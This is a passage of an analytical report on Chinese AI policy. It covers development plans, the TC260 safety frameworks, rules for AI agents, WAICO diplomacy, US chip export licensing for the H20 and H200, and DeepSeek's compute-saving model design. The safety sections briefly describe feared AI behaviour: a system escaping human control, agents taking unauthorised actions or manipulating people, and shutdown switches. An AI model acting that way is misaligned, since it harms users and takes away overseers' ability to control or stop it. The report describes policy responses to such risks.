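None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which the government expects to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. It also expects research spending to grow by more than 7% a year. Both targets are "anticipatory", meaning not binding, while some of the environmental and food targets are binding.

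In 2017 the State Council set 2030 targets of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and 10 trillion yuan for related industries. In July 2026 Xi put the "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more. NDRC chief Zheng Shanjie said that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*. The categories may differ from those used in 2017, but if they are close, China has reached one of its main economic targets for AI about four years early and has not raised the other.

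Readers disagreed about the plan's tone. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called it "remarkably subdued" about AI and said this was odd, since Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top models on one index. Researchers cited by MIT FutureTech thought the plan sounded confident, and one contrasted this with Chinese science officials' worry five years earlier about falling behind. Both readings could be right, since the plan could be confident about technology in general but cautious about AI.

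### Using AI or reaching general AI first

Many foreign analysts say that Beijing cares more about using AI than about being the first to build general AI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The published targets support this view, as the AI+ plan sets target adoption rates for 2027 and 2030 but no goal for general AI. The Five-Year Plan covers the subject in part of one sentence, where the government encourages work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A separate passage on brain science calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Neither passage gives a date, budget or lead agency.

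But the plans are a poor guide to how much Beijing would mind coming second. Government plans mainly assign work to ministries and provinces, which have far more to do in spreading AI through hospitals and factories than in training models. Companies do most of China's frontier research and choose many of their own goals. A government short of advanced chips also has good reason to set targets it can meet without them. And if Chinese leaders did want to win a race to general AI, announcing it would give Washington another reason to tighten chip controls.

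There is also direct evidence of wider ambition. Xi spoke of winning superiority, and the State Council wanted breakthroughs in very large clusters, which are especially useful for training the largest models. The newer plans did not cancel the 2017 goal of leading the world in AI theory and technology, as well as applications, by 2030.

So the claim holds for Beijing's instructions to its officials. They set numerical targets for wide use of AI, use their most urgent language for Chinese-made chips and software, and support frontier research without setting a deadline. Wide use and frontier research both depend on chips. The documents do not show that Beijing would be content to let the United States reach general AI first.

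### Two versions of a safety framework

The most detailed official account of AI risk comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards under CAC's direction. It released the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024 and a much fuller second version on 15 September 2025. Neither version is binding.

TC260 distinguished risks inherent in the technology, such as biased data or leaks of personal information, from risks in its use, such as deepfakes, fraud and help with making weapons. Sources disagree about when it added "derivative" risks, the indirect effects on jobs, energy use and education. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards project in China, says this category was new in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter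 article, says it was already in the first version, from 2024. The difference is mainly in the headings, because the 2024 text already mentioned effects on employment. According to Geopolitechs, that text also considered the extreme case of an AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control.

TC260 wrote the 2025 version with China's computer emergency response centre and with help from universities, research laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. The document covers nearly 30 risks and introduces five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. A system's grade depends on its purpose, its capability and how widely people use it. A weak chatbot with few users would rank far below a highly capable system running part of a power grid.

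"Loss of control" has two meanings in the 2025 text. In a passage on weapons, it means losing control of knowledge, since AI systems might give terrorists information about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. TC260 proposes keeping such sensitive material out of training data. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, the phrase means people losing control of an AI system, the first risk on the appendix's list. TC260 advises developers to build in human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", which would let an operator shut the system down.

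An emergency switch works only if the operator notices the problem in time and controls the computers running the system. Nobody has that control over all the copies of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. Chinese companies release many such models. TC260 warned that flaws in them could spread to products built on them, and that criminals could adapt them to cause harm. It proposed little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, but find the remedy unsatisfying.

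Chinese specialists thought the change in emphasis was important. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new version had brought existential risks into policy. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said the framework's core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang wrote on CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. That list combines the Party's usual concerns with those of AI safety researchers elsewhere, much as the word *anquan* means both security and safety.

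The framework could still lead to binding rules. In January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

Sheehan and Singer expect China's binding AI rules to remain focused mainly on political content. In October 2025 they judged that Beijing still gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice, and that China trailed the United States in testing for frontier risks.

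### What the agent rules ask of developers

CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions on AI agents on 8 May 2026. A CAC official said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "loss of behavioral control", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

The central requirement is to divide an agent's decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. A shopping agent, for instance, might compare prices freely but need approval before paying. Users must be able to know what the agent does and must keep the final say, and the agent must not go beyond what they have authorised.

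The three agencies also want developers to build rules and guardrails into their agents. They call for a verifiable record of what an agent did in important uses, perhaps on a blockchain. They say developers should keep agents from using human-like behaviour to manipulate people, and should guard against addiction and emotional dependence among children and the elderly.

Oversight depends on what the agent is used for. In sensitive sectors, CAC and the relevant regulator will decide which uses to permit and can require developers to register products, test them and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, the agencies mostly rely on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow the rules of the platforms that distribute their agents. They also support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security.

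Developers can read most of this as a guide to what regulators are likely to demand later. The opinions set no fines or deadlines, and many passages direct officials to "explore", "study" or "improve" something. Much of the text promotes agents and lists 19 areas for their use, from factory scheduling to court documents. The section on online information includes "public opinion guidance".

Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts consider American warnings about runaway agents overstated, because people can limit an agent's compute, spending and permissions, or shut it down. The argument is reasonable for an agent with a narrow task and a single operator, but it weakens as companies connect agents to one another and give them more authority, both of which the three agencies encourage.

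### A world AI organisation in Shanghai

Beijing's international proposals have dealt more with access to AI. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Cao, 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*). He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and named the shortage of chips as one of the obstacles to its development.

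The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan's 13 points cover topics such as open-source communities, computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, Beijing proposed that governments assess AI risks, manage them by category and severity, and share information about threats. It also supported the United Nations' plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The plan was not binding and, like Xi's 2023 initiative, included no way to check what governments or companies did.

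In September 2025 China presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" at the UN General Assembly, which Sheehan and Singer describe as a relatively vague call for other countries to spread AI through their economies as China was doing. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said preparations for the new organisation were speeding up and all parties were welcome to join.

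Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been established in the city. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand also attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

In the official English text of *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said that AI should always remain under human control and that governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he had at the Politburo session. In the same passage, he called on countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Beijing had long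 made this complaint about the chip controls, though Xi did not name the United States.

His specific promises were to developing countries. Over five years China would offer them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It would set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system.

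### Safety agenda or bid for influence

There is good evidence that Chinese leaders are worried about controlling AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects comments from specialists. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, notes that Xi's speech at the conference was his first known use of "loss of control" for AI in particular. In January he had raised the same danger about future technologies in general. Another, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, observes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in passing. Lu connects safety's new prominence with the progress of Chinese models, which made the risks less distant.

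The domestic documents are stronger evidence than the speech that the government takes the risk seriously. CAC launched the second safety framework at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and TC260 has used the framework to draft standards for Chinese companies. The government would have little reason to do that work if it cared only about its image abroad. The Party also has a selfish motive for taking the risk seriously, because it would lose control of any system that escaped human control.

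The Chinese government's worries may still differ from those of foreign safety researchers. Arcesati says it is unclear whether Chinese leaders are concerned about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech interpreted human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power. Lu points out that China still sets only modest requirements for the general-purpose models that underlie its many AI applications.

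The main evidence that China is seeking influence is what it offers other countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to lead developing countries towards Chinese technology. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and builds its services around them will find it hard to switch. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks the message was aimed at the many countries without a frontier AI company, and doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality and diversity above its own political preferences. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese ones.

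Washington is seeking the same kind of influence. Three days before Li's proposal, the Trump administration published an AI action plan that included exporting American chips, models and software to allies. Developing countries can also gain from training, weather warnings and free models, whatever China's motives are. But none of Xi's specific promises would limit what Chinese developers may build or require them to show their safety tests to foreigners. China's concern about control therefore seems real in its domestic policy, but its diplomacy has so far been mostly about influence and access to technology.

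Releasing open-weight models puts these aims in conflict, because it wins users abroad but gives up control over what those users do. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, Xi offered to lead an open-source AI community for the group, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. According to *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026), this was the first of five proposals, ahead of trade, digital industry, smart factories and engineering talent. *AI To Smart Manufacturing* (2026), citing a Chinese embassy post, reported that China would support cooperation on large language models and hold seminars and training courses.

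Xi made the offer the same month his state security minister published an article warning about US models, and while Beijing was considering curbs on Chinese models (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*). Schaefer had concluded from the July speech that Beijing was not ready to give up open source, though she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. Arcesati could not tell whether the talk of curbs came from fear of what the models might do or of losing Chinese know-how to foreigners.

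## April 2025 to autumn 2026: the H20, the H200 and Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

Beijing's plans of 2025 and 2026 called for Chinese-made chips, but many Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's. In those years, Washington stopped sales of the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, then allowed sales again, and later licensed the much stronger H200. Each time Washington relaxed its controls, Chinese officials discouraged or limited purchases.

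### The H20: stopped in April 2025, allowed again in July

On 9 April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely. The H20 was still below the TPP thresholds, so they based the requirement on the speed of its memory and its links to other chips. They told Nvidia that Chinese buyers might put such chips in a supercomputer.

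The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the quarter to late April before the requirement took effect, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply contracts it could no longer use.

US officials had given a military reason for the April licence requirement, but they soon treated the H20 as part of the trade talks. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the US government had assured it of licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in talks with China in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over magnets made with Chinese rare earths. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese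 business outlet Caixin, likewise describes the April requirement as an important bargaining chip in the tariff dispute.

In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales under the new licences. He said he had first asked for 20%. Lawyers questioned whether the payment was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. In late August Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a rule requiring the payment.

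The sums involved turned out to be small. Nvidia's H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter to 26 October 2025, and 15% of that is $7.5 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

### The CAC summons and advice not to buy

Lutnick may have made the H20 harder to sell. On 15 July he said on television that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in August that some Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting and that CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had responded by discouraging purchases of the H20.

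On 31 July, CAC publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" security risks in the H20. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. CAC pointed out that members of the US Congress wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches".

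The concern about tracking had some basis. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location verification on exported AI chips, and the Trump administration's July action plan recommended exploring the idea. Both proposals concerned future chips, so they gave Beijing a reason to distrust later purchases but were little evidence of a problem with the H20.

Most of what followed is known only through unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Two days earlier, the market regulator had announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law after buying the networking company Mellanox. The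 regulator had opened that antitrust investigation in December 2024.

Officials set stricter limits for state-funded projects. On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported that they had required new data centres receiving any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters said most Chinese data centres had received some state funding, so the rule could affect far more than government computing. Companies building data centres without state money could still, in principle, buy from Nvidia.

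### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

China was also building leverage over Washington. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and other equipment. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and magnets containing them. Some foreign carmakers soon had to halt production lines for lack of magnets, which explains why Lutnick put magnets and the H20 in the same deal.

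On 29 September BIS extended its Entity List limits to subsidiaries of companies on the list. On 9 October MOFCOM announced much broader rare earth controls, adding five more metals and claiming authority over goods made outside China. From 1 December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods to another country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. MOFCOM also planned to review case by case any licence application involving advanced chips, the equipment used to make them, or AI with potential military uses.

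The design resembled the US foreign direct product rule, which Beijing had condemned for years. China's version could have disrupted the factories that supply Nvidia, because chipmaking equipment contains rare earth magnets and other components. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software" from 1 November.

Neither government carried out its threat. Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026. The United States suspended the new ownership rule, lowered one set of tariffs from 20% to 10% and put off a planned increase in another. The White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. China kept the April licence requirement for the first seven metals, so it could still slow shipments without announcing anything new.

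The truce gave Washington a reason to avoid new technology controls, because Beijing could respond by cutting off metals that American factories could not quickly replace. In December the *Financial Times* reported that the administration had dropped plans to sanction the MSS over hacking and would avoid major new export controls to protect the truce. These decisions are better evidence of Chinese leverage than the sale of Nvidia chips, since Beijing mostly turned the chips down.

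The leverage also had limits. High prices and fear of a cut-off encourage other countries to open their own mines and refineries, much as US chip controls encourage Chinese chipmaking. And BIS eventually tightened its controls again, with its November 2026 rule on rented chips.

### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the announcement also covered AMD's comparable MI325X, and the US government would receive a 25% fee. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

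BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into force on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits seem to have been chosen to include AMD's MI325X, which performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of about 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second.

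Sellers had to meet several conditions to qualify:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s at home, it could send China at most 500,000.
- The exports could not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment.
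- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and the seller had to give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The policy covered only exports from the United States, so the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the country on their way to China. This allowed them to be tested there and let Washington collect its 25%. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that a presidential proclamation of 14 January imposed a 25% tariff on certain imported chips not intended for American use. Importers that re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation ruled this out. Because the tariff was a tax on imports, it avoided the most obvious constitutional objection to the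 H20 payment.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a BIS press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This was a milder version of Lutnick's argument that Chinese developers should depend on American products. Critics in Congress objected that the chips would help China's military and its AI companies.

The H200 was a much more serious offer than the H20. The table compares both with the Ascend 910C, the leading chip in Huawei's Ascend line when Trump made his decision:

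| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB a second |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB a second |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | 128 GB | 3,200 GB a second |

The H20 has only about a fifth of the 910C's processing power, but its memory is a quarter faster. That makes it poor for training but good for running models, which depends heavily on memory speed. Beijing could therefore discourage H20 purchases without giving up much training capacity. The H200 beats the 910C on every measure in the table and has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. It also works with the Nvidia software that most developers already use. The table's figures are for single chips, and Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking many Ascend chips together.

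### Many licences and few deliveries

Chinese companies appeared eager to buy the H200. Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that they had ordered more than 2 million for 2026, at about $27,000 each. Two weeks later it reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the chip in, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already said that China was "rejecting" the chip. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted his remark when BIS published the rule.

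Washington kept issuing licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records in November 2026, and PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives the main figures. By 11 May, Nvidia and AMD had filed 21 applications to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-linked companies. BIS had approved the sale of 879,868, about a quarter. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

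The Pentagon lists those four buyers as having ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. It added some of them only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the approvals raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought an approval rate of one in four showed a real process. BIS said several agencies had been consulted.

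The records described the chips as "approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, South China Morning Post, 2026) makes clear that he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

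By then Beijing had started to relax its position a little. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be less than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for running models. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) put this at less than half of what the companies had requested. That implies requests for over 400,000 chips, far fewer than the American applications covered. Sellers may have applied for more than they expected to sell, and Chinese companies may have requested only what they thought officials would allow.

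The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The NDRC had to approve each purchase. US licences allowed some buyers up to 100,000 chips each, but regulators wanted most of these kept off the mainland. They directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run the chips.

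US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but goods going from there to the mainland still pass through Chinese customs. A chip with Washington's permission to enter Hong Kong could therefore still need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two unnamed sources told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes.

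Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be roughly 90,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. These sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter.

Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned the week before amid allegations about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia computing power to Chinese firms.

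### Why Beijing would refuse chips it says it should be able to buy

Beijing condemns the US chip controls but also blocks the chips that Washington allows. These positions are compatible because Beijing objects largely to Washington's power to decide what China may have. Buying under licence leaves that power in place, and may increase it if Chinese companies build their products around chips that need a new American approval each year.

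Beijing probably limits purchases of Nvidia chips mainly to protect the market for Chinese ones. Huawei and its smaller rivals need large orders to pay for development, and they need developers to use their software, find its faults and write programs for it. Each large purchase from Nvidia takes away some of those orders and developers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

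The terms reported in July fit this explanation well. Officials were prepared to let in some H200s for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, while reserving the running of models for domestic suppliers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The ban in state-funded data centres also guarantees Chinese chipmakers some customers.

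Fear of another cut-off would also be a reason to limit purchases of Nvidia chips. Washington allowed sales of the A800 and H800, then restricted them within about a year. It stopped sales of the H20 after Chinese companies had ordered billions of dollars' worth. A company that had planned around the H200 would have faced the same problem in November 2026, although this time Nvidia stopped the shipments itself while the US licences were still in place.

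Security suspicions explain Beijing's limits less well. If CAC were convinced that Nvidia's chips had back doors, it would be strange for the government to let leading AI companies train their most valuable models on them. The suspicions better explain the limits on government use, where even a small risk may be unacceptable. Beijing also had a more ordinary reason for caution, because the January rule sent the chips through American laboratories and required sellers to tell the US government who would use them remotely.

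Beijing may also have shown little interest in the H20 and H200 as a bargaining tactic, to avoid making concessions on other issues in return for them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Easing them would have helped Huawei make more of its Ascend AI chips, so the request fits the policy of self-reliance better than asking for Nvidia chips would. But the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and Beijing limited purchases even when no deal was close, so bargaining was probably a secondary benefit.

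The policy is costly for Chinese AI companies. Reuters said Chinese chips had yet to match the H200's capabilities, especially for training. According to one of its sources, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

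Companies also looked for weaker Nvidia products they could buy without a US licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. Even if only some of these cards arrive, the orders suggest the companies wanted far more Nvidia hardware than they were getting.

Beijing has accepted slower progress by its AI companies in exchange for a larger market for its chipmakers. It let in a few H200s, which suggests that it knows its limits on Nvidia chips slow those companies down. How well this works depends on how quickly Huawei and others can increase production. If they cannot meet demand, keeping Nvidia out leaves Chinese developers with less compute without increasing Chinese chipmakers' sales.

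### Bessent's "paucity of orders"

On 20 November 2026, after returning from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" as they tried to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind" and said that Washington needed no further limits on older Nvidia chips.

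He was right that China had taken few H200s and that self-reliance was the reason. But "a paucity of orders" understates demand from Chinese companies. Reuters had reported orders for more than 2 million, and the black-market prices point to a shortage. Patrick Moorhead, a chip industry analyst, told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised the imports. Nvidia partly blamed Washington, saying that the licensing process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

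The Chinese government has not publicly explained its H200 import limits, and neither the NDRC nor MIIT answered questions from Reuters about the chips in Hong Kong. The MFA blames Washington for the wider dispute. On 12 November a journalist asked its spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US Entity List, had obtained several H200s. Mao said she was not aware of the case, then accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing Chinese institutions", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

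Chinese media have offered other explanations. A Global Times headline in March cited an analyst who said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China. This is close to Bessent's explanation but leaves out his view that China is far behind. Caixin attributed the end of shipments in November to Nvidia and found its new managers clearly more cautious about China than Huang had been.

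## 2025 and 2026: how Chinese developers work with limited compute

Chinese AI developers have far less compute than their US rivals because of Washington's chip controls and Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips. They have coped by designing models that need fewer calculations, moving work to Huawei's chips, and using Nvidia chips rented abroad or bought from smugglers.

### DeepSeek-V3: 57 days on 2,048 chips

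DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and followed it in January 2025 with R1, a version trained to reason step by step. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's report that training V3 had cost under $5.6 million.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation behind it. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 H800 hours (an H800 hour is one H800 chip running for one hour).

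| Stage | H800 hours |
|---|---|
| Main training (14.8 × 180,000) | 2,664,000 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training (refining its answers) | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The total of 2.788 million chip-hours works out to 1,361 hours, or about 57 days, on each of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives an estimated cost of $5.576 million.

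The hours are believable because they imply a speed that a well-run cluster can reach. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and its main training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 343 trillion operations a second per chip, or roughly a third of the H800's top speed on 16-bit numbers.

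But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said, as well as salaries, data, chip purchases, and the cost of running the model for users. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The $5.6 million can fairly be compared with the cost of another developer's final run, but not with a company's whole budget.

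### Fewer and cheaper calculations

V3 was cheap to train partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters in a layer are divided into many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. V3 has 256 of these experts in a layer and uses eight of them at a time, plus one that handles every token. It therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, for each token. A model of the same size that used all of them would need 18 times as many operations.

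Mixture-of-experts models save computation but need more memory and more communication between chips. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be in memory, and they are too big to fit on one chip. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on one of Huawei's systems, DeepSeek spread V3 over groups of 32 H800s to process users' prompts. The chips in each group constantly pass tokens to one another, which was awkward on the H800 because Nvidia had slowed the links between chips to comply with the 2022 export rule.

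Compressed attention saves memory. To produce each new token, a model uses information from the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores numbers for every earlier token in the KV (key-value) cache, which grows with the text and takes up scarce high-bandwidth memory. V3 stores a compressed version of these numbers, which Huawei's paper says can shrink the cache by up to 93.3%.

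*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and describes a model that alternates between two methods. The first merges the cache entries for each small group of tokens into one, scores the merged entries for relevance, and uses only the highest-scoring ones. The second merges much larger groups and uses all the merged entries. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. However, merging may lose details, and the scoring may miss an entry the model needs.

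Low-precision arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the memory the numbers need and roughly doubles a chip's speed. Small rounding errors can build up and spoil training, so DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training but kept higher precision where errors would do the most harm. In V4, it stores the experts' parameters in 4 bits. This mainly saves memory, because existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

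US developers can also use all of these methods, since they can read the same papers. The methods let a company get more from each chip, and a rival with ten times as many chips gains as much per chip by adopting them.

### What the newest models disclose

Chinese developers have since made their models larger, while using a smaller share of them at a time:

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
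|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
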